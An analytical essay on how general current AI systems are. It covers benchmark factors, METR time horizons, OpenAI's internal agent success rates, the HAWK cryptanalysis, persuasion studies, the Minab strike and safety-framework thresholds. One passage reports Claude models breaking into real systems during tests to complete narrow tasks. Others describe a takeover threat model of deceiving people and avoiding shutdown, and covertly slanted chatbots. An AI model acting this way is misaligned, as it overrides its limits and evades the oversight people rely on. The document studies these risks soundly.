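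The choice of tasks also matters, because a weakness that the usual benchmarks don't test won't show up in the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from clinical psychology and gave them to ten models, most of them from 2025. The models' overall results correlated strongly with their average on standard benchmarks (0.86), but their results on the picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning, hardly correlated with it at all (0.09). In another test, where models searched boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 in one version that used only images and 0.99 when the researchers added the same information as text. Current models may do better on these tests.

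### What could make scores rise together

Scores could rise together even if improving one ability did nothing for the others. If a school uses a large donation to hire better teachers in every subject, its pupils can improve at both Latin and swimming, even though extra Latin lessons would not make anyone swim faster. Similarly, AI companies may be raising many scores at once by spending more on every part of a model's training.

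*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor found in earlier studies is largely a proxy for model size, since bigger models tend to do better at almost everything. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size from each score. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size contributes to several separate abilities, and the scores reflect those abilities plus some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, without a dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

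Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date alone explained about half of the differences between models in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the drop could have been due to chance. Newer models differ from older ones in size, data and training methods, so we can't tell from the date which of these caused the improvement. Epoch AI also warns that correlations look higher when a comparison includes models released years apart, because such models differ on almost any task. Among models released around the same time, benchmarks will probably agree less than the headline figures suggest.

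Krakauer found signs that the general factor weakened as models changed. On four benchmarks, the leading dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among later ones, by which time developers had begun training models to reason at length. The earlier group had eight models and the later one had four, so this is weak evidence at best.

Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness contrasts two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The essay slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional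 at advanced mathematics. It treats developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy that data if skills transferred freely between tasks.

Both explanations predict that a model with a high score in one field will probably have high scores in others that developers care about. They differ on tasks that nobody has trained models to do. Progress in mathematics would be a reason to expect progress on those tasks if the deep explanation is right, but a much weaker reason if the contingent one is. Under the contingent explanation, general improvement would also slow down if companies could no longer afford to train for everything. Giving models a task unlike anything in their training would help test this, but outsiders rarely know what the training included.

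### How broad one model can be

The breadth of a single model is more direct evidence of generality than correlations across many models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which almost completed ARC-AGI-3, also set records in mathematics and science. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body, so researchers try to design new proteins that will stick to a chosen target. They usually do this with specialised AI models such as RFdiffusion. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, a model working on one target proposed two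 ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and building blocks that would produce those fits.

For the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequence of amino acids that makes up each protein and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for every target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, though in a separate experiment. In a second test, the researchers redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

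The 10.9% came from a general model and narrow systems working together, so it doesn't show what GPT-6.2 could have achieved alone. It does show that a model that also writes software and solves puzzles can do a useful part of a specialist's job. We can't tell from the result whether this skill came from broad training or from a large amount of protein data. The answer affects how much we should expect from the same model in a field OpenAI hasn't prepared it for.

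## How test scores compare with performance in real work

In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. That month OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a calculation on grids of numbers that computers do constantly in graphics, engineering and AI. The textbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n grids. The proof shows that for very large grids the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected it to take about n² steps.

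These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence of how well AI does most other work, because mathematics is unusually easy to check.

### Why proofs are a special case

Each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can check every step if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI used Lean for the matrix exponent. With a proof checked this way, people don't have to trust the person or AI that found it, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

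A reliable checker also makes a low success rate much more useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300), and the checker will identify it. A model that has a good business idea 1% of the time is far less useful, because somebody has to work out which of 300 plausible ideas is the good one.

Errors do get through when nobody has formalised a proof. On October 6 OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mistake was still found within a day, and whether a sign is wrong can be checked objectively.

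METR studied how AI companies used agents in early 2026. It found that when progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making code run faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

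### Testing judgment directly

METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require the kind of judgment AI researchers need. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

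The same article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This more favourable result could be consistent with the previous one if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its researchers would use. In that case, the models have improved a lot in a year but still can't do this part of the researchers' job.

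In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a benchmark of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark, which contains 763 critiques of 287 positions. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including how strong it is and how central its target is to the position. The model scores the same critiques, and its error is a weighted sum of the differences between its scores and the rater's. Half the weight is on the overall rating, so if the rater gives a critique 0.8 overall and the model gives it 0.4, that adds 0.2 to the error.

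Unlike a proof checker, this method can't distinguish a mistake from a disagreement, because a model loses marks for differing from the rater even if the rater is wrong. The result should therefore be treated with caution, though the task also seems hard for models in a way that mathematics is not. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which covers critiques scored on the same qualities, reports that letting models reason before they answer typically doesn't help. Reasoning at length is one of the main things that made models good at mathematics, so this is some evidence that the skill doesn't fully carry over.

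### What happens when researchers delegate

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its own staff gave them, twice the share in March. The Rundown AI also gives figures for longer tasks.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. An earlier OpenAI report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company produced similar figures for January to July. An AI system classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

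Leaving out the uncertain cases could substantially distort the reported success rate. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks are also likely to be the hardest to check, so even OpenAI's data on real work may lean towards checkable tasks.

The September report also shows that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once to help agents in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

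Changes in what researchers delegated make it harder to tell how much of the improvement since March is due to better agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks to do with inference, which means running a trained model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and a fifth were checks on training runs, the overall success rate would be 36%. Raising that share to four fifths would raise the rate to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

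The table could also understate how much the agents improved, if the tasks within each range became harder. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before.

Keeping the task the same and changing only the model avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The newer model helped more on this task, but progress on it can be measured by timing the script. The pilot can't show whether newer models help as much with work that is hard to check.

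An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can still be very useful if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her three hours. She spends half an hour checking the result, then does the task herself if the agent failed. On average she saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 hours, or about 53 minutes. If checking takes two hours, she loses about 37 minutes on average.

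OpenAI's staff evidently find agents worth using. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2.

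### Naam's comparison

METR's time horizons for the best models are many hours long, which seems hard to reconcile with agents that fail most three-hour tasks. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks the long horizons are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For each company's model, Naam estimated a METR time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimate was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's.

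He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

The twelve-minute figure is roughly consistent with the agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. A 46% success rate means odds of 0.85 to 1, and the 35% rate on tasks twice as long means odds of 0.54 to 1, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds by about 37%. If that pattern also holds for short tasks, the agents would succeed half the time on tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes.

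The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of an 80% success rate. At 50%, the best public models in METR's November update reached about 27 hours on checkable tasks, which is about 12 times 2.2 hours. The gap is still big, although the two sets of data cover different models.

Naam's first of three objections to his own argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the best measure. His benchmark horizons are estimates, not results of running each model on METR's tasks. The 26.7-hour figure is especially uncertain, since METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

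Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare those two companies' internal results with the best models from any company. But it can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each internal result with an estimate for the same model. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has, and he calls its secrecy irresponsible.

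The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is more serious. A researcher might ask an agent to get a good result from an idea that doesn't work. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Impossible tasks would also make the internal horizon grow slowly even if agents were improving fast. This is much less of a problem for METR's tasks because people have completed most of them.

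### Are the two kinds of task comparable?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. The tasks differ from OpenAI's data in other ways too.

| | METR's time-horizon tasks | OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | METR, which gives each model the same set | Researchers, whose choices change over time |
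| How long a person takes | Mostly timed, using skilled contractors new to the task | Estimated |
| What counts as success | A program scores the result | An AI system judges the outcome, and unclear cases don't count |
| Background knowledge | The instructions contain nearly all of it | Much of it may be in old code and conversations |

The human times may matter most. METR's contractors don't know the project, so they work more slowly than people who do. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites a small comparison in which METR's own engineers fixed problems in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. He concludes that METR's horizons are inflated. He also objects that METR had only about three successful attempts per task, and that it recruited the people who made them largely through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour.

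If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task estimated at 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.5 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. However, OpenAI doesn't specify whose time it is estimating, and the 5- to 18-fold range comes from a handful of tasks in one organisation's code.

Errors in the human times can also affect METR's figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking people's failed attempts into account made the horizons 28% to 47% longer.

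Very short horizons are hard to estimate precisely. The statistician William Fithian found that in METR's data, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Naam's internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes both fall in this range. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a small change in the success rate could move the horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which would shrink the gap from about 200-fold to about 13-fold.

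So Naam's ratios aren't a good measure of how much benchmarks overstate performance in real work. He is probably right that they overstate it, though, because METR found the same thing in its experiments. In its original 2025 study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half, though those models are now old. In later work, METR found that agents' performance on the same tasks dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

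### What could explain the gap

Occasional slips that add up over a long task don't seem to fully explain why agents fail more often at longer tasks. If the chance of a slip were the same at every step, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so they should have succeeded at about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they succeeded at 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. However, researchers may choose long tasks more carefully than short ones.

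In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something about particular tasks seems to make the model fail, since random slips would have produced mixed results on most tasks.

A single step may be what makes an agent fail at a long task. *On Jaggedness* points out that an agent can't complete a sequence of tasks reliably if it is bad at any one of them. If an agent does nine steps correctly 99% of the time and a tenth only 40% of the time, it finishes the whole job 37% of the time. A person who helped with only the tenth step would raise that to 91%. This would fit OpenAI's finding that successful long tasks often involved an intervention.

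The difficult step might be working out what the researcher wants. People often give vague instructions and expect a colleague to fill in the gaps. To test this, OpenAI could ask the researchers to write down exactly what would count as success for a sample of failed tasks, then have the agents try again. If most attempts then succeeded, unclear instructions would be the main problem.

Alternatively, the agent may understand the request but not know enough about the project. Comparing agents with skilled newcomers could test this. If both fail at the same tasks, then succeed after reading the project's notes and old discussions, the agents lack context rather than ability. The speed of METR's engineers on their own code shows that context can make a very large difference to people.

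Slow feedback could also be responsible, in two ways. An agent fixing a program can run the tests every few minutes and correct its mistakes, but an agent choosing a research direction may get no sign of whether it chose well. Slow feedback also makes it harder to train models for such work with reinforcement learning. To separate these effects, researchers could give agents a quick test of success on a kind of task that was probably not in their training. If the agents improved sharply, the main problem was the lack of feedback during the work; otherwise, they probably lacked the skill.

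Attempts to settle this with existing data have made little progress so far. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple properties of tasks that would explain why AI finds some harder than others, and found little or no support for any of them. The paper attributes this mainly to the limits of its method and data. Similarly, METR has not established why agents do better on MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, than on its usual tasks. It suspects that the MirrorCode tasks are easier because they have precise specifications that a program can check, because companies already train their models on similar tasks, or both.

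OpenAI may already have some of the evidence in its records of when people stepped in to help an agent. If people mostly explained what they had meant, the instructions were unclear. If they mostly supplied facts about the project, the agent lacked context. If they mostly told the agent that it was pursuing a bad idea, its judgment was poor, and clearer instructions or more background would help less.

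## Whether a system must be general to be dangerous

An agent that can't choose a good research direction may still be very good at breaking into computers. The reassuring argument that gaps in a system's abilities make it safer depends on the assumption that only a general system could do very great harm. Whether that is true depends on how the harm would happen.

In misuse, a person uses a system's skill to do damage. The system may need only that one skill, because the person can make the plan and do everything else. In over-reliance, people trust a system with a job it does badly. This requires no generality, and a more general system might make fewer mistakes. Finally, an agent might pursue a goal that nobody intended. To cause a catastrophe this way, it would have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it, which takes a much wider range of abilities.

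### A specialist feat by a general model

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), its designers wanted it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to break it. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

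The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key with a strength of n bits takes about 2^n steps. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, which is about 67 million times less. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK's designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the intended security, and the scheme would then lose much of its appeal. They withdrew it the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real system at risk.

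Breaking HAWK is a narrow feat, but Mythos Preview used many abilities to do it. It reviewed the research literature, worked through the mathematics, ran experiments and wrote software to confirm the result. The Anthropic researcher who worked with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. A program that could only break HAWK would have been just as great a threat to HAWK. But a general model acquired the skill, so dangerous skills may well arrive as a by-product of general progress.

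The HAWK case also shows why the gap between benchmarks and real work is little reassurance here. An attacker can check whether they have broken a code by trying the key. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from start to finish, which made it easy to verify. Its other main result was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The model found that attack in about a week, but nobody could run it in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. Someone trying to steal data could confirm a working attack by using it and, as with computer-checked proofs, could fail many times before succeeding.

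Defenders can use the same skill. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it, and the review process was meant to find such flaws before anyone relied on the scheme. If a criminal had used the same skill to find a similar flaw in a cipher that banks already use, it would have done great harm.

### How persuasive AI is in different settings

Persuasion is another skill that people could misuse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This was true even when the human experts chose the issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses.

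The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how many facts and arguments they could present before the conversation ended, and they may not have had any special insight into people. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

We can't infer from a result like this how much AI will change opinion in a country, because the participants had agreed to a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes after enforced exposure. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore consider both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it.

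Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The models may not have this advantage in an election, because voters usually have to choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot but may see an advertisement without choosing to.

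A company could avoid that problem by secretly slanting a chatbot that people already use for other things. This would probably have less effect on each person, because the chatbot would have to wait for the topic to come up and couldn't say much without revealing its slant, while an openly persuasive chatbot can present all its evidence at once. If the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it supplies, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a covert chatbot would lose much of that advantage.

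A weaker method of persuasion can be as dangerous as a stronger one if it reaches more people. Suppose a political campaign offers voters an openly persuasive chatbot, and 1 voter in 50 agrees to talk to it. If each of them moves by 20 points on a 100-point scale, average opinion moves by 0.4 points. Suppose instead that a company secretly slants a chatbot that half of all voters already use. If each of those users moves by only 1 point, average opinion moves by 0.5 points. A persuasion test can measure a model's skill, but the danger also depends on who controls the model, how many people use it and whether they know it is meant to persuade them.

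### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The military's preliminary inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that officers had used outdated data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its full investigation.

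The original mistake in the records was human. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database, so the people planning the strike never saw the note.

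The dispute is about how much AI contributed. US forces planned their attacks with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. With its help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg, in an investigation summarised by Torpey, that the Minab site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

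Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, had given a different account in March. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the analysts behind the target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school.

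Reports also conflict about the role of Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets. It is unclear whether anyone did target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

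Most of these claims could be true together. People could have made the original mistake and also failed to catch it because they trusted Maven too much. In that case, having a human make the final decision gave little protection, because the person approving the target may have assumed the software had checked the records. Radiologists seem to have made a similar assumption in the 2004 mammography trial, taking an unmarked film to mean there was no cancer.

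Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and it has reportedly found some already. This supports Albergotti's view that better software could have prevented the strike. It also suggests that Maven previously lacked a check that some of its users were counting on.

The mistake was harder to catch because, according to Bloomberg's sources, the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation. The Defense Department had also cut the staff of its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90% in recent years, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

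Even if software doesn't make mistakes more common, it can increase their number by letting people act faster. Suppose that 1 in 500 entries on a target list is wrongly recorded as military. A force that strikes 100 of these targets has an 82% chance of hitting none of the mistaken ones (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82). If it strikes 13,000, the number of targets O'Connor gives for the first month, it should expect to hit about 26 of the mistaken ones. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

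Whatever the final report concludes about Maven, a system like it can contribute to such a disaster without general capability, as long as it is fast and trusted and people are ready to act on its recommendations. Its power can therefore be much greater than its capability.

### An agent with the wrong goal

An agent can do some damage with a modest goal and a few strong skills. Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

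Causing a catastrophe against people's wishes would be much harder. An AI agent would probably have to get money or computing power, deceive people, change its plans when they failed and avoid being shut down, which it would have a reason to do whatever its goal was. Being bad at one of these things could make it fail, just as a single weakness can make an agent fail at a long software project. Uneven capability therefore offers some protection against this danger. For example, if a great chess engine had a badly chosen goal, the only result would be strange chess moves.

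An agent's weakness offers protection only while it matters and the agent can't get help with it. An agent that is bad at forging documents, for example, could pay a person or use another AI system to do it.

### Many narrow systems working together

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the idea of systems filling each other's gaps much further. He argued that a large collection of AI systems, which he called AI services, could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent, even if none of them was such an agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that produces bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service translates a document and then stops.

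The crucial step in Drexler's argument is that developing AI is also a task, so services can do it. One might collect training data, another might train a model and a third might test it. If no existing service can do what somebody needs, the collection can build a new one. The whole collection can therefore learn new tasks, although each service does only one. In a talk on the same idea, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in his term "comprehensive AI services" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He expected agents to exist in such a world as useful products, but not to be central to it.

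If Drexler is right, we could get nearly all the benefits of a general agent without building one that has long-term goals and a reason to resist shutdown. But we could also get many of the dangers. A group that wanted to design a weapon could use one service to search the literature, another to plan experiments and another to order supplies, and each request might look harmless by itself.

One reply is that coordinating the services is a general skill. Suppose somebody tries to open a chain of clinics using only narrow services. Someone or something has to divide the project into tasks, choose a service for each, notice if the architect's plan leaves no money for nurses, and decide what to give up. That takes some understanding of medicine, building and finance, and the judgment to tell when a service has produced a bad answer. If software does all this, the collection of services includes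 a general system.

Drexler's supporters could answer that coordination can also be divided among separate services for planning, budgeting and checking. They could point out that companies build aircraft that no single employee fully understands. However, those companies employ managers who can handle unexpected problems outside their own field, so the example doesn't show that narrow services are enough.

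The reply is more reassuring about unintended goals than about misuse. A collection of services with no general coordinator could hardly pursue a long-term plan of its own, and METR has found that today's agents are relatively weak at strategic judgment. But a person can act as the coordinator. In the HAWK project, one person without the specialist knowledge kept the project organised while several AI agents did most of the work and exchanged messages about their ideas. Someone who wanted to do harm could organise a project in the same way.

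### Why safety frameworks use capability thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will test and what precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks usually set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that crosses one triggers stronger precautions, such as better security or limits on who can use it, even if the model is not AGI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has one threshold for automating AI research and another for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

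Developers have good reasons to assess dangerous skills separately. A company can test whether a model gives expert-level help with a dangerous task without first settling what AGI means. An overall score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can also hide a model's ability in one dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws. The right precaution also depends on the skill, since refusing questions about dangerous viruses does nothing to stop a model from sabotaging the company's own research.

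The thresholds apply to unintended goals as well as misuse. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic's framework had at first come into force mainly because of the risk of serious misuse by people. The August report discusses catastrophic risks from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

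Capability thresholds have two important weaknesses. First, a test can underestimate a model. GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and a criminal with a better harness could get more out of a model than its developer did. Second, thresholds capture little about how people set up and use a system. A test for weapons knowledge would not have shown that officers might expect Maven to check old records, and a test of persuasiveness would not show that a chatbot's owner had secretly slanted it.

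### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some models were misaligned. METR based its agreement mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on their training or Anthropic's safeguards.

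How long the risk stays low depends heavily on why it is low. A bank's money might be safe because the vault is strong, because the staff are honest, or because none of them knows how to open the vault. The last protection ends as soon as somebody learns how. Likewise, limited capability protects people from a misaligned model only until a more capable one arrives.

METR had little confidence in the other reasons. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, it also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

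The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it didn't remove anything. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and did not affect their conclusions.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic gave METR much more access for this review, including extensive data that outsiders can't see. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models, as of 15 July, was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

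## Is AI progress steady or accelerating?

An early warning helps only if people have time to act on it, which depends on how fast AI is improving. Some people call AI progress steady and others call it explosive, sometimes based on the same numbers.

### Three kinds of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity increases by the same amount in every period, and exponential when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. A time horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 3 and 4 in successive years is growing linearly, while one that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 is growing exponentially, with a doubling time of a year. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter over time.

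*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on intelligence explosions, works through an example of the third kind. The growth law is dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where A is capability, and growth is exponential if ε is 0. In the example, ε is 0.39 and the initial growth rate, if constant, would double capability every 4.5 months. But the rate rises by 31% with each doubling, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months, the second 3.0 and the third 2.3. An infinite number of doublings would fit into 16.65 months, whereas steady doubling every 4.5 months would multiply capability by only 13 in that time. Infinite growth is impossible in reality, so something must slow it down, though capability could rise a great deal first.

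Even steady exponential growth can look explosive. If a horizon doubles at regular intervals, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, an ordinary chart shows a curve that keeps getting steeper. A logarithmic chart, on which every doubling takes up the same height, shows a straight line. Both charts are correct, because the horizon is accelerating in hours gained per year but steady in doublings per year.

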